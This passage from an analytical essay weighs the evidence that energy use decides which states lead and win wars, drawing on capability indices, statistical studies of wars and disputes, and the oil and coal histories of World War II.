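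The United States led the second transition, to oil, electricity and the internal combustion engine. By the start of World War II it controlled about half of the world's known petroleum. Britain was heavily committed to coal, had little oil at home and was slow to adopt electricity. Thompson suggests that a leader's investment in one source of energy may hold it back when the next one arrives.

He also thinks a levelling-off in energy consumption per person can show that a leading state has got most of what it can from its fuel. British consumption levelled off from about 1910 to 1945, and American consumption from the 1970s. He acknowledges that better efficiency and the decline of manufacturing would also flatten consumption. A country that gets more from each unit of energy could look as if it were running out of room to grow.

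The rest of Thompson's list is a bigger problem for the theory. He counts nine periods of leadership since the tenth century, which also include those of Genoa, Venice and Portugal and an earlier British period based largely on the sugar trade. Only the last two, Britain's industrial period and the American one, involved a full change of energy source, so a state could lead without a new fuel. Thompson can reply that such leads were weaker, and he does say that Portugal in 1517 was far less dominant than the United States in 1945. He also leaves open whether future leaders will need a new fuel, since the information industries that have developed since 1973 did not depend on one.

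Thompson says that leadership of this kind is not world hegemony, so even if he is right about energy, his cases provide little support for the sufficiency claim.

### Energy use relative to the rest of the world

A state's lead in energy use also depends on how much other states use. In a 2020 post on his blog, Economics from the Top Down, the political economist Blair Fix divided energy use per person in Britain, the United States and China by the world average. Britain was close to the average when it first colonized North America. It reached about seven times the average by the late nineteenth century and began to decline before 1904. The United States stayed at about six times the average from 1900 to 1970 and had fallen to 3.8 times by 2018. China fell far below the average in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and was at about 1.3 times the average in 2018.

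Fix acknowledges weaknesses in his data. He joined several datasets that disagree with one another. His American series has an early peak just before independence, which he doubts is real because the energy and population figures may cover different territory. He found no good energy data for China before 1965, so he inferred earlier values from estimates of economic output. The fall and rise in Chinese energy use before then therefore reflects estimated output. His world average before 1800 comes from Morris's estimates, so his record is not independent of Morris's.

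The ratio also has a mathematical limit, which is much higher for small countries. China has a fifth of the world's people, so it could reach only five times the average even if it used all the world's energy. Comparing China with the rest of the world, instead of with an average that includes China, raises its 2018 figure from 1.3 to about 1.4.

The country that uses the most energy per person may not use the most in total. By Fix's ratios, China used about a quarter of the world's energy in 2018 and the United States about a sixth, although the average American used almost three times as much as the average Chinese person. Britain at its peak used seven times the world average per person, but it had only 2 or 3 percent of the world's population, so its total was no more than about a fifth of the world's energy. A defender of the sufficiency claim could argue that this lead was too small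 to test the claim.

Fix draws a stronger conclusion than his data allow. He holds that an empire succeeds to the degree that it concentrates energy in its core. If success means a high energy ratio, the ratio cannot also be evidence that energy brings success. His longest series shows why a separate measure of power is needed. Before industrialization, the West's energy use was highest relative to the East's about 4,000 years ago, around the time of the Akkadian Empire in Mesopotamia. Akkad had no power over China, and the ratio was high mainly because Chinese farming had started later.

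### Which came first

High energy use could make a state powerful, power could give a state access to more energy, or something else could cause both. Knowing whether energy use or power rose first helps to distinguish these explanations, although the records are coarse.

By Morris's scores, the West moved ahead in war-making before it moved ahead in energy. For 1700, he gives the West 0.35 points for war-making and the East 0.15, while he estimates that the West captured 32,000 kilocalories per person and the East 33,000. The energy gap is well within his margin of error, so the two were about equal. The war-making scores are rough judgements, but if they are even approximately right, European armies and navies were already ahead.

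British history supports the same conclusion. Britain already had Europe's strongest navy in the eighteenth century, when warships ran on wind. About 90 percent of the increase in its energy use per person between 1700 and 1900 came after 1800. Coal may have helped earlier by supplying iron and industrial wealth for the wars against France, but Britain's large energy lead came after its victory in 1815. This is consistent with Thompson's theory, in which a first burst of growth helps the leader win a major war, and victory helps it achieve a second, larger burst while its rivals recover.

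The energy theory fits some declines better than others. Britain's relative energy use began to fall several decades before it lost its position to the United States, as one would expect if changes in energy use preceded changes in power. American relative energy use has been falling since about 1970. Thirty years later, however, the Soviet Union had collapsed and American military power, in Morris's words, "dwarfed all rivals". Thirty years may be too short a delay to count against the theory, but nobody has specified how long the delay should be.

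Conquest can bring in energy. Morris cites an estimate that taxes and tribute raised incomes in Roman Italy to about two-thirds above those in the rest of the empire. A single rubbish heap in Rome contains the remains of 25 million jars that carried about 200 million gallons of olive oil to the city. Much of the energy in the empire's core was therefore a result of Roman power. Modern leading states have also used their power to secure fuel. Thompson describes Britain and the United States competing for control of oil reserves between the world wars.

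A common cause is also plausible. Skilled metalworkers can make both cannon and steam engines, and a state that can borrow cheaply can pay for both fleets and canals. The best argument against this explanation is that coal lay under Britain long before anyone there built a navy, so British power cannot explain why the coal was there. But China also had coal, and burned it in large amounts seven centuries earlier without becoming an industrial power, so having coal was not enough without an engine and a reason to build one.

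Four leading states are far too few to show whether energy use predicts leadership, and only two of them completed an energy transition. If there were only two serious candidates for leadership each time, random guessing would get two out of two right a quarter of the time, and four out of four about 6 percent of the time. The cases are also not independent, because Britain learned from the Dutch and the United States learned from Britain. Besides adopting new fuels, Britain and the United States shared a language, had similar laws and were protected by the sea, and any of these traits would fit the two cases as well as new fuels do.

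Thompson and Zakhirova also add to the problem by choosing states that had already become leaders. A fairer sample would include countries that adopted a new fuel early but never led. Belgium, for example, had plenty of coal and was the first country in continental Europe to industrialize, but it never became a great power.

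## Statistical tests on wars and disputes since 1816

Four leading states are too few to test the ranking claim, but states have threatened or attacked one another more than two thousand times since 1816. The Correlates of War Project, which the political scientist J. David Singer founded at the University of Michigan in 1963, lists these cases and estimates the resources of the states involved. The project defines a *militarized interstate dispute* as a case in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. It counts a conflict between states as a war only if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, so most disputes are much smaller than wars.

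If the ranking claim is right, the side with more energy should win most of these wars and disputes. Researchers have run similar tests many times, but usually with measures that combine energy with other factors.

### How the capability index works

The most widely used of these measures is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* covers 1816 to 2022 and has six components: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. A state's CINC score for a given year is the average of its shares of the all-state total for each component. The score lies between 0 and 1, and energy carries one sixth of the weight.

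Suppose the world contains only two states:

| Component | State A | State B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military spending (millions) | 45 | 55 | 45% |
| Military personnel (thousands) | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| Iron and steel (thousand tons) | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Energy (thousand tons of coal equivalent) | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% |
| Total population (millions) | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Urban population (millions) | 4 | 6 | 40% |

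A's shares average 0.492 and B's average 0.508, so B ranks slightly higher although A uses four times as much energy. If A doubled its energy use, its share of the world's energy would rise from 80 to 89 percent. That would add only 0.015 to its CINC, though here that is enough to put A ahead. A state that used all the world's energy but had none of the other components would have a CINC of 0.167.

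One component can still change a score substantially. An early release of the data listed Russia as having 15.2 million military personnel in 2000 instead of about one million. Correcting the typing error cut Russia's CINC from 0.11 to 0.05.

Energy probably matters more to the index than its formal weight suggests, because other components of the index also depend on energy. Blast furnaces burn a lot of coal, so a state that makes more steel usually uses more energy, and a larger population needs more food energy.

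The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017), written for version 5.0, describes CINC as an attempt to capture what scholars agreed were the main components of a state's capabilities, rather than to predict as well as possible who wins. CINC leaves out political institutions and the competence of security officials because they affect how efficiently a state uses its capabilities, so it doesn't directly measure that efficiency.

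### What counts as energy

Under the version 5.0 rules, the energy component covers coal, petroleum, natural gas and electricity from sources other than fossil fuels, such as dams and nuclear plants. The project takes what a state produces, adds imports, and subtracts exports and any increase in stocks. The oil a country burns therefore counts in full even if all of it is imported. To add the energy sources together, the project converts them into tons of coal, counting a ton of crude oil as 1.429 tons of coal.

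The project leaves out wood, peat and animal waste because it considers the amounts too small to qualify as industrial energy. Its four categories also exclude food and fodder. The component therefore measures only commercial fuel, which is much narrower than energy capture. By this measure, Britain would rank far above China in 1840, because coal supplied so little of China's energy.

The energy figure is zero for many poorer states in the early decades. If the first figure for a state is 10,000 tons of coal or less, the project generally assumes that the state used none before then. Spain has zeros from 1816 to 1830, Japan from 1860 to 1868 and Thailand from 1887 to 1934. People in these countries cooked, smelted metal and fed animals throughout those years, so the zeros show only that they used little or no commercial fuel.

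Where the first figure is higher, the project fills in the earlier years by assuming that energy use per person developed as it did in a similar country. It uses Austria-Hungary for Russia before 1860 and for the Ottoman Empire before 1898. Russia and the Ottomans went to war in 1828 and again in 1853, so the energy figures for the two main opponents in both wars are extrapolated from Austria-Hungary's.

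The project's method of converting electricity into coal equivalents also favours inefficient countries. For years before 1970, it counts a kilowatt-hour from a dam as 123 grams of coal, the amount that contains the same energy. But a coal power station that is 30 percent efficient burns about 410 grams to produce a kilowatt-hour. Two countries could run identical factories on the same amount of electricity, and the project would record more than three times as much energy use for the one that burned coal as for the one that used dams.

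### Beckley's test of net resources

In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley argues that this is a general problem with counting energy use as power, because energy is an input. If a factory burns twice as much coal as another to make the same goods, it adds more to its country's CINC score but gives the country nothing extra to use against a rival. The project includes energy on the grounds that higher consumption points to a larger manufacturing base. Both arguments can be correct, and which one matters more in a given comparison depends on whether the country that burns more fuel also produces more.

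Beckley wants to compare states by their net resources. Nobody has good figures for the costs of production, welfare and internal security over two centuries, so he uses a substitute from the economic historian Paul Bairoch, which multiplies a country's gross domestic product (GDP) by its GDP per person. This is the same as

GDP² / population,

so if two countries have equal output, the one with fewer people to support ranks higher.

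For example, suppose country P has a GDP of 1,000 and 100 people, and country Q has a GDP of 800 and 20 people. Output per person is 10 in P and 40 in Q. Multiplying GDP by output per person gives P a score of 10,000 and Q a score of 32,000, so Q is more than three times as strong by this measure despite its smaller economy.

In 2020, Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz proposed a more literal measure of what is left over, called *surplus domestic product*. It is GDP minus the cost of keeping the population alive. If subsistence costs 3 units per person, P has 700 units left and Q has 740, so Q is still ahead, but only by about 6 percent. Beckley's formula may therefore give the right winner but greatly exaggerate the size of the advantage.

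For each measure, Beckley checked how often the side that ranked higher won. His sample was 54 bilateral wars (one state on each side) and 276 disputes.

| Measure | Wars won by the higher-ranked side | Disputes won by the higher-ranked side |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 68% | 64% |
| CINC | 70% | 64% |
| GDP × GDP per person | 78% | 70% |

All three measures predict winners better than a coin toss. CINC correctly predicted about 38 of the 54 winners, and a fair coin would do at least that well only about twice in a thousand attempts. States with more material resources therefore tend to win wars, though they lose about three in ten. The ranking claim implies this pattern if energy is correlated with the other components of CINC.

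The case for net resources over CINC is weaker. A gap of eight percentage points across 54 wars is about four wars, or 42 correct predictions instead of 38. Beckley applied both measures to the same wars, so only the wars for which their predictions differed can show which is better. If there were just four such wars, and net resources predicted all of them correctly, luck alone would produce that result one time in 16. If there were ten, and net resources predicted seven correctly, luck would produce a result at least that good about 17 percent of the time. Recoding two or three wars could remove most of the gap.

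Net resources predicted the winner in about 193 of the 276 disputes, and CINC in about 177. A gap of 16 is better evidence than a gap of four, but the same pairs of states often have several disputes, so the sample contains less information than 276 unrelated contests would.

Beckley also reran 24 published studies, replacing their measure of power with GDP times GDP per person. This improved the statistical model's fit to the data in most of the studies. The result gives some support to his measure, but many such studies concern the causes of conflict rather than who wins. A model that better fits the data used to build it also may not predict new cases better. Beckley's remaining evidence comes from histories of rivalries, including Britain and China, and the United States and the Soviet Union.

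### Predicting disputes from the same data

Researchers usually convert CINC scores into a *capability ratio*, one state's score divided by the sum of both states' scores. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel (2019) found this ratio "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how disputes end.

This result and Beckley's 64 percent can both hold because the two tests differ. Most disputes end in stalemate, and Carroll and Kenkel's model has to predict stalemates as well as victories. Beckley's percentages concern only which side won. A measure can be a fair guide to which side wins but of little help in predicting whether either side will win.

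Carroll and Kenkel built a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, by applying machine learning to the same underlying data. They entered each of the six components as a separate predictor in a set of statistical models, rather than averaging them, and combined the models' forecasts into a probability for each outcome. The models could therefore account for patterns that an average with fixed weights cannot, for instance if fuel matters more between two industrial states than between two agrarian ones, or if a large army helps only above a certain level of spending.

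By Carroll and Kenkel's measure, the DOE score predicts outcomes about ten times better than the capability ratio. The improvement may still be modest, because the ratio predicts very little. If the ratio reduced prediction errors by 1 percent, for example, a tenfold improvement would reduce them by only 10 percent. Carroll and Kenkel also replaced the standard measure with the DOE score in 18 other studies, which usually improved both the fit to existing data and the prediction of cases the model had not seen.

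The DOE score is fitted to dispute outcomes, so it could be circular, judging power by who won. Testing it on disputes that were not used to fit the models guards against this. The improvement is therefore evidence that the six components contain useful information that is lost when CINC averages them.

Miles Williams's *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook on conflict data, suggests that the choice of measure matters less. Williams has compared many measures and reports that they all correlate strongly, so switching from one to another seldom changes a study's findings much. But measures that agree about most pairs of states, such as the United States and Haiti, can still disagree about close contests, which are the hardest to predict.

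Another way to improve on CINC is to measure armies and navies directly. *Material Military Power* (2023), by the political scientist Mark Souva, measures military strength for each year from 1865 to 2019 and leaves out civilian resources such as fuel and population. Such a measure suits a short war, which the two sides fight mostly with the weapons they have at the start. In a long war, each side must replace its losses, so fuel and factories matter more. If energy helps states win, its advantage over a count of existing forces in predicting the winner should therefore grow with the length of the war. Comparing the predictions of energy and Souva's measure in short and long wars would help test the ranking claim.

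### How armies fight

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that an army's methods matter more than the quantity of its resources. He found that the standard measures of resources predict the winners of wars since 1900 little better than a coin toss. He explains this by a set of methods that European armies worked out during World War I, which he calls the *modern system*. Attackers spread out, use the terrain for cover, and advance in small groups while artillery and machine guns keep the defenders' heads down. Defenders set up positions one behind another and hold troops back for a counterattack. Modern firepower can destroy even a large army that neglects these methods.

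Biddle tested the theory on battles in which numbers and methods predicted different results. In Operation Goodwood, in Normandy in July 1944, the British attacked with more than a thousand tanks after a huge air bombardment. The Germans had a few hundred tanks but a deep defence with reserves behind it, and they stopped the attack after about 11 kilometres. In March 1918, a German army with only a modest advantage in numbers broke through British positions that were weak in depth, and advanced farther than any army on the Western Front had in more than three years.

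Biddle used a computer to simulate a tank battle from the 1991 Gulf War. He kept American technology the same but corrected Iraqi mistakes, such as badly dug positions and a lack of sentries. American losses rose sharply. This suggests that the war's lopsided result came from the combination of advanced American weapons and Iraqi forces that did not know how to protect themselves from them.

Biddle's cases show how widely armies can differ in conversion efficiency, but they cover only battles. Better methods may win individual battles while resources still decide a long war. Germany lost World War I eight months after its breakthrough, against a coalition with far more people, industry and fuel.

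### How often the weaker side wins

A very large lead in resources might decide a conflict even if a modest one does not. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied such leads in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001). He multiplied the size of each side's armed forces by its population, then halved the stronger side's result to allow for its other commitments. He kept the conflicts in which this halved result was still at least five times the weaker side's, which left 197 between 1800 and 1998, including colonial wars and insurgencies.

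The stronger side won about 71 percent of them. The weaker side's success rate rose in each half-century:

| Period | Conflicts won by the weaker side |
|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 12% |
| 1850–1899 | 21% |
| 1900–1949 | 35% |
| 1950–1998 | 55% |

The threshold is less extreme than it sounds, because before the halving the stronger side needed a tenfold lead in the product of soldiers and population, and slightly more than three times as many of each would be enough. Neither number measures energy, but the strong sides of the late twentieth century were often industrial states fighting in much poorer countries, so many probably had an even larger lead in fuel than in soldiers. If energy leads decided wars, one would not expect these states to start losing more often just as their energy use was growing quickly.

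Arreguín-Toft attributes the results to strategy. He distinguishes direct approaches, which aim to destroy the enemy's armed forces, from indirect ones, such as guerrilla warfare, which aim to destroy the enemy's will to fight. The stronger side won 76 percent of the time when both sides took the same kind of approach, but the weaker side won 63 percent of the time when they took opposite approaches. Guerrillas avoid battles in which the stronger side could use its firepower, and they try to prolong the war until the stronger side gives up. More weak actors learned to fight this way after 1945.

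Other changes could explain part of the trend. During the Cold War, many weak actors received weapons from one of the superpowers, so counting only their own resources understates what they fought with. Nationalism also made foreign rule harder to impose. Nineteenth-century governments often used mass killing to suppress resistance, but many later governments faced more opposition to it at home and abroad. Because these changes overlapped, the trend is not enough to determine how much strategy contributed.

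The sufficiency claim also depends on what counts as a win. A guerrilla army usually wins when the stronger side withdraws, even if that side could still destroy any city it chose. Such a defeat shows that the stronger side could not control the country with the losses and expense it was willing to accept. Decisive strategic advantage requires control of the whole world, so these defeats are more relevant to it than lost battles between regular armies.

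### Which confrontations become wars

All these studies cover only contests that took place, but a weak state may give in before a contest starts. This *selection effect* can hide much of the influence of resources.

Suppose that in 80 of 100 confrontations, one side has a large lead in energy and would win a war 95 percent of the time. In the other 20 the lead is small, and the side with more energy would win 55 percent of the time. If all 100 led to war, the side with more energy would win 87. Now suppose the weaker side gives in without fighting in 75 of the 80 lopsided cases. Of the 25 wars that remain, the side with more energy wins about 16, or 63 percent. A researcher who looked only at wars would conclude that energy was a poor predictor of victory, even though it decided most of the confrontations.

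The weak states that do fight may also have advantages the index misses, such as mountains, a skilled army or a secret promise of help. But strong states can choose their targets, and if they attack only when they expect to win, they will win more often than they would in a random sample of confrontations. The list of wars alone is not enough to determine which bias is larger.

In his own analysis, Williams used data on pairs of states from 1816 to 2014 and adjusted for whether they were neighbours, how far apart they were, whether either was a major power and how long they had been at peace. He found that a state was more likely to start a confrontation with another if its CINC was higher relative to the other's. But when he ignored who started the confrontation, pairs with a larger gap in CINC fought less often.

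Williams presents the two results as contradictory and says he does not know why they differ, but both could be true. Suppose each of two equal states has a 1 percent chance per year of starting a fight, for a total of about 2 percent. In an unequal pair, the stronger state might have a 1.2 percent chance and the weaker 0.3 percent. The stronger state then starts most of the fights, but the pair fights less often overall. This could happen if weak states tried to avoid wars they expected to lose. The effects are small. By Williams's first estimate, a state with ten times its rival's CINC has only about 21 percent higher odds of starting a confrontation than an equal would, and the odds are very low to begin with.

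A mismatch between power and benefits may also be necessary before a state risks a fight. Carroll and Kenkel repeated an earlier study by William Reed and colleagues with the DOE score and found that conflict was most likely when the state that benefited least from the existing arrangement had far more power. A strong state that already has what it wants has little reason to fight. Its power may have the greatest effect in cases the data don't record, because other states have already adjusted to its demands.

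### Coalitions and resolve

Beckley's 54 wars had one state on each side. This restriction makes the comparison cleaner but excludes both world wars, the Korean War and the Gulf War of 1991, which were among the largest mobilizations of fuel and industry in history. Wars against coalitions are especially important for testing the sufficiency claim, because anyone trying to dominate the world would probably face a coalition.

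Adding up the allies' resources would overstate what they can use together. If three allies have 20 units of energy each and keep half at home, they bring only 30 of their 60 units to the war, less than a single rival that can use 35. They may also disagree about strategy, or each may hope that the others will do the fighting. But leaving out supporters who never declare war would understate a side's resources, because their fuel and weapons may keep a weak army in the field.

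*Resolve*, the willingness to accept the losses of a war, can also cancel a large lead in energy. In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), the political scientist Andrew Mack argued that a great power fighting a small opponent far away does not risk its own survival, while the opponent often does. The great power therefore has less reason to keep fighting. For example, if a state has 20 times its opponent's energy but devotes only 3 percent of it to the war, it brings the equivalent of 60 percent of the opponent's total energy, which is less than the opponent brings if it devotes 70 percent.

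Arreguín-Toft objects that great powers often persuade themselves that a small war is vital, so greater strength does not reliably mean weaker resolve. Researchers also risk inferring resolve from the result, by assuming that the loser cared less. They could measure resolve separately using figures on conscription, taxes and the share of output spent on a war, as long as they collected them without regard to who won.

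### The missing test of energy alone

None of these studies isolates energy from the other components of power. Beckley compares GDP with CINC, which combines energy with soldiers, steel and population, and the results for the two measures differ by only about one war. Carroll and Kenkel come closest because they enter energy as a separate predictor, but the accuracy of their whole model does not show energy's contribution.

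The data for a more direct test are public. A researcher could take each state's energy use in the year before a war, to avoid counting fuel burned because of the war, and record how often the side with more energy won. The researcher could then predict outcomes from the other five components, with and without energy, and check whether including energy improved predictions for wars not used to fit the model. For early wars, the researcher would also need estimates of energy from food, wood and fodder, because otherwise many states would appear to have used no energy.

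Even then, steel production and energy use rise and fall together so closely that a model might not be able to separate their effects. With so few wars, a modest effect would also be hard to detect. If the other five components picked 70 percent of the winners in Beckley's 54 wars and adding energy raised this to 75 percent, the difference would be fewer than three wars. There are enough disputes to detect a smaller effect, but many ended after a threat or a minor clash in which neither side used more than a tiny fraction of its energy.

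## Histories where the larger energy supply won: World War II and the American lead of 1945

Most of the disputes in those statistics ended before either side had burned much fuel. But in World War II, Broadberry and Harrison estimate in *The Economics of the Second World War* (2020), the major economies devoted 50 to 70 percent of their national income to the fighting, and Germany and Japan fought on until their forces could hardly move. Beckley left the war out of his sample because there were coalitions on both sides, so the war is also new evidence for the ranking claim.

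### Coal, oil and output on each side

In 1944 the Allies mined roughly twice as much coal as the Axis. The United States mined about 620 million tons, Britain nearly 200 million and the Soviet Union 121 million. Germany mined about 350 million and Japan 107 million.

The gap in oil was much wider. The United States produced 70 percent of the world's oil in 1945, according to Goralski and Freeburg's *Oil & War* (1987). Its output was 4.7 million barrels a day, or about 230 million tons a year. Germany had plenty of coal but little oil, so its chemical industry made liquid fuel from coal, using several tons of coal for each ton of fuel. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official inquiry that collected German company records and questioned German leaders, reported in *Strategic Bombing Surveys* that the synthetic plants produced 316,000 tons a month in early 1944. That was about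 a sixtieth of the American rate. Romania and Hungary supplied about a quarter of Germany's liquid fuel in 1943.

Japan had even less oil. It had 43 million barrels in storage at the end of 1941, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946). American wells produced that much every nine days in 1945.

The Allies' advantage in total output was about as large as their advantage in coal. In *The economics of World War II* (1998), the economic historian Mark Harrison estimates that the Allied great powers had 2.4 times the GDP of the Axis great powers before the war, 2 times in 1941 and 3.3 times in 1944. From 1942 to 1944 the Allies built at least two and a half times as many combat aircraft as the Axis, three times as many guns and five times as many tanks.

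A comparison of the two coalitions' energy supplies in 1942 would have correctly predicted the winner. Comparing individual countries works less well. Germany mined about three times as much coal as the Soviet Union, yet the Soviet army drove the Germans back to Berlin. Japan also mined more coal than the Soviet Union in 1942 and 1943, and made about as much steel. But the whole coalition's energy mattered on the Eastern Front too, because the Soviet Union had help from its allies and Germany had to keep most of its fighter planes at home to meet British and American bombers.

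### Axis victories with fewer resources

For the first two and a half years, though, the side with fewer resources kept winning. Harrison attributes this to surprise, speed and skill in concentrating forces. In 1938 Britain and France, with their empires, had 1.4 times the GDP and 2.7 times the population of Germany, Italy and Japan. Much of that advantage lay in poor colonies that could contribute little to a war in Europe. Without the colonies, Britain and France had 70 percent of the GDP of the three Axis powers.

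Japan's early victories are harder to explain away, because the United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that Japan's economy had about a tenth of the potential of America's. Within months of attacking Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Japan had taken the Philippines, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia), with fewer than 15,000 of its soldiers killed.

The formula *E* × *e* can be applied here by using output in place of energy. In 1940 Japan spent 17 percent of its output on war and munitions, and the United States spent 2.6 percent. If Japan's output is 10 and America's is 100, Japan's effort was 1.7 and America's was 2.6. The American effort was only about 50 percent larger, and the United States had to divide its forces between two oceans. Japan committed about 1,700 aircraft to its opening attacks, while the Allies had 1,290 land-based aircraft across the Pacific, most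 of them obsolete. By 1943 the United States was spending 45 percent of its output on the war and Japan 42 percent. At the same ratio of outputs, the American effort was almost eleven times Japan's.

A large energy lead may be worth little until a country has had time to turn it into weapons. Japan's leaders understood this and expected the United States to need 18 months to two years to go on the offensive. They hoped that it would then accept a compromise rather than fight a long war.

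Conquest also narrowed the Allied lead in GDP, to 1.3 to 1 if the territory each side held in 1942 is counted at its 1938 output. But conquered territory produced less than it had in peacetime. In a chapter of Broadberry and Harrison's book, Hein Klemann calculates that the countries Germany occupied together had about twice Germany's output but covered less than 30 percent of its war spending. Germany extracted 30 to 40 percent of national output from France, the Netherlands and Norway, and far less from the poorer farming regions of the east.

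### How Germany ran out of fuel

American bombers could attack the synthetic fuel plants in large numbers only after long-range fighters had worn down the German air force in early 1944. The first big raid came on 12 May. Output from the plants fell from 316,000 tons a month to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September, and within six months Germany had used up almost all its stocks.

Earlier attacks on industry had failed. In 1943 the Americans bombed the factories around Schweinfurt that made about half of Germany's ball bearings, and production there fell to 35 percent of its earlier level. The Germans drew on stocks, redesigned equipment to use other bearings and moved machines elsewhere. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no measurable effect on essential war production. The economist Mançur Olson concluded from cases like this that no particular good is essential, because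 an economy can usually meet its essential needs in several ways.

Germany had no such alternative for its aircraft and tanks. The fuel plants were too large to disperse, and the bombers came back whenever repair crews got one running. Bombers attacked Leuna, the largest plant, 22 times, dropping 18,328 tons of bombs in 6,552 flights. Its output averaged 9 percent of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. Maxwell Air Force Base's *WWII Allied 'Oil Plan' devastates German POL production* reports that only about 15 percent of the bombs aimed at oil targets hit them. An attacker with less fuel and fewer aircraft could not have sustained a campaign that missed so often.

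The air force suffered first. In September 1944 it accepted 3,375 new fighters, the highest monthly total of the war, while the synthetic plants produced only 5,000 tons of aviation gasoline. Even if aircraft already in service got none, that was about 1.5 tons for each new fighter, enough to fill a Messerschmitt 109 five times. The air force cut pilot training, and manufacturers ran in new engines for half an hour instead of two. Only a minority of the new fighters appeared in combat, and the Survey could not establish what had happened to the rest.

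The German army began its December 1944 offensive in the Ardennes without enough fuel to finish it, and counted on capturing Allied stocks. When this failed, many armoured units abandoned tanks that had run out of fuel. In early 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks at Baranov, on the Vistula, to stop the Soviet advance, but the tanks lacked the gasoline to move and the Soviets overran them. Germany's synthetic fuel plants had also supplied nitrogen and methanol for explosives, and by the end of the war the Germans were adding rock salt to the explosive in their shells to stretch the supply.

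This chain from fuel to defeat is the best direct evidence that energy decided battles. It doesn't show that oil decided the war, because Germany was already retreating in the east and had lost control of its airspace before the first raid on Leuna. The Survey was also an American assessment of American bombing, although its production figures came from German records.

### How Japan lost the oil it had conquered

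Japan went to war partly for oil. The United States and Britain cut off its supply in July 1941, and the navy's stocks shrank. Japan conquered the Dutch East Indies and gained the wells it wanted, but the oil still had to cross thousands of kilometres of sea.

American submarines sank about 55 percent of the merchant shipping Japan lost, and from 1943 they prioritized tankers. Japan expected 28.5 million barrels of oil from the Dutch East Indies in 1944 and received just under 5 million, according to *January-May 1945, Cutting the Empire in Two*. By April 1945 imports had stopped. A submarine carried about 300 tons of diesel oil, while a large tanker could carry 10,000 tons or more, so sinking one could deprive Japan of over 30 times the fuel the submarine carried. Many patrols sank nothing, but each tanker sunk was also lost for future voyages. Bichler and Nitzan describe this kind of sabotage,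 in which one side gains by reducing the other's supply.

The effects resembled those in Germany. Japan's front-line pilots had started the war with 500 to 800 flying hours. By the last year of the war, Japan had so little aviation fuel that it drastically cut pilot training and even combat flights. A shortage of tankers to refuel warships at sea contributed to its defeats in the two great naval battles of 1944. Admiral Takeo Kurita, who commanded the main fleet at Leyte Gulf that October, told American interrogators that he had entered the battle without knowing whether he had enough fuel to return. Goralski and Freeburg treat his testimony as proof that oil decided the battle. But Kurita had lost a fleet and had reason to blame his fuel supply rather than his own decisions.

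The dates also limit how much the oil shortage can explain. Japan lost four aircraft carriers at Midway in June 1942 and many of its best pilots in the following months, but its oil imports did not begin to fall until August 1943.

### Total resources or where they were used

Harrison and the historian Phillips O'Brien disagree about how the Allied lead produced victory. Harrison argued that the war became one of attrition after 1942, in which the richer side could absorb mistakes, replace its losses and build up overwhelming numbers. "Ultimately, economics determined the outcome," he wrote in 1998. He also stressed wealth per person. Poor countries other than the Soviet Union tended to fall apart under heavy attack, as China did after 1937, because farmers stopped selling food to the towns and governments lacked the means to ration it.

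O'Brien examines what each country built and how it lost that equipment. In his chapter of Broadberry and Harrison's book, he notes that aircraft took up about half of Germany's munitions output or more, and tanks well under a tenth. Land battles destroyed surprisingly little of this equipment. *Your Book Review*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on O'Brien's work, reports that Germany lost about 350 armoured vehicles in the ten most intense days at Kursk in July 1943, perhaps the largest tank battle in history, and built more than 12,000 that year. Those losses were about 3 percent of the year's armoured vehicles and, by O'Brien's estimate, about 0.2 percent of annual output.

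In O'Brien's account, the Allies destroyed most Axis equipment before it reached combat. They cut off raw materials so that factories built fewer weapons, and they bombed the factories. They also caused heavy losses on the way to the front, as badly trained pilots flew faulty aircraft over long distances. At times Japan lost up to twice as many aircraft outside combat as in it.

In *World War II*, a review of O'Brien's book, Harrison (2015) accepts much of this. He adds that the Soviet Union put only a third of its munitions spending into aircraft and ships, compared with 65 to 83 percent for the other powers. But he thinks O'Brien undervalues soldiers and territory. By Harrison's count, Germany lost 800,000 men at Stalingrad, and aircraft need land to fly from. He argues that each country divided its effort so that another ton of steel would do about as much good in a tank as in a ship,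 and that no single theatre was decisive.

If O'Brien is right that the Allies won largely by destroying their enemies' fuel, shipping and factories, then part of their 3.3 to 1 energy lead in 1944 was a result of winning. Their 2 to 1 lead in 1941 is a fairer test because it came before most of that damage, and the side with the lead still won. But the Allies also had more people, land and industry, so the war can't show that energy was the reason they won, and it is only one case.

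### Why oil gave America more power than coal gave Britain

Toprani (2021), in *Hydrocarbons and Hegemony*, distinguishes primacy, or being first among equals, from hegemony, which includes influence over other countries' internal affairs. He argues that coal sustained Britain's primacy but did not create it, because Britain was already preeminent in 1815. Coal then helped Britain stay ahead as navies changed from sail to steam, and other fleets depended on British coaling stations.

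Coal gave Britain only limited leverage over other countries, because other European countries mined their own and many competing firms ran the British industry. Oil came from relatively few places, two of them near the United States, and most of it travelled by tanker, so the strongest navy had power over both buyers and sellers. Few countries could store more than a few months' supply. Buyers also needed dollars, so in 1941 Washington could block Japan's oil purchases by freezing its bank accounts.

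The United States also used its control of oil against its allies. When Britain, France and Israel seized the Suez Canal and Sinai in 1956, President Eisenhower withheld oil and credit until they agreed to withdraw. Britain had about a month's supply of oil left, according to Goralski and Freeburg.

Toprani's argument is more about control over other countries' energy than about how much energy a country uses. American firms still dominated the oil trade in the 1970s, after the Soviet Union and Saudi Arabia had overtaken the United States as producers. American control of oil also depended on the navy and the dollar, so it was partly a result of American power. It gave Washington little leverage over the Soviet Union, which had its own oil.

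### The American lead in 1945

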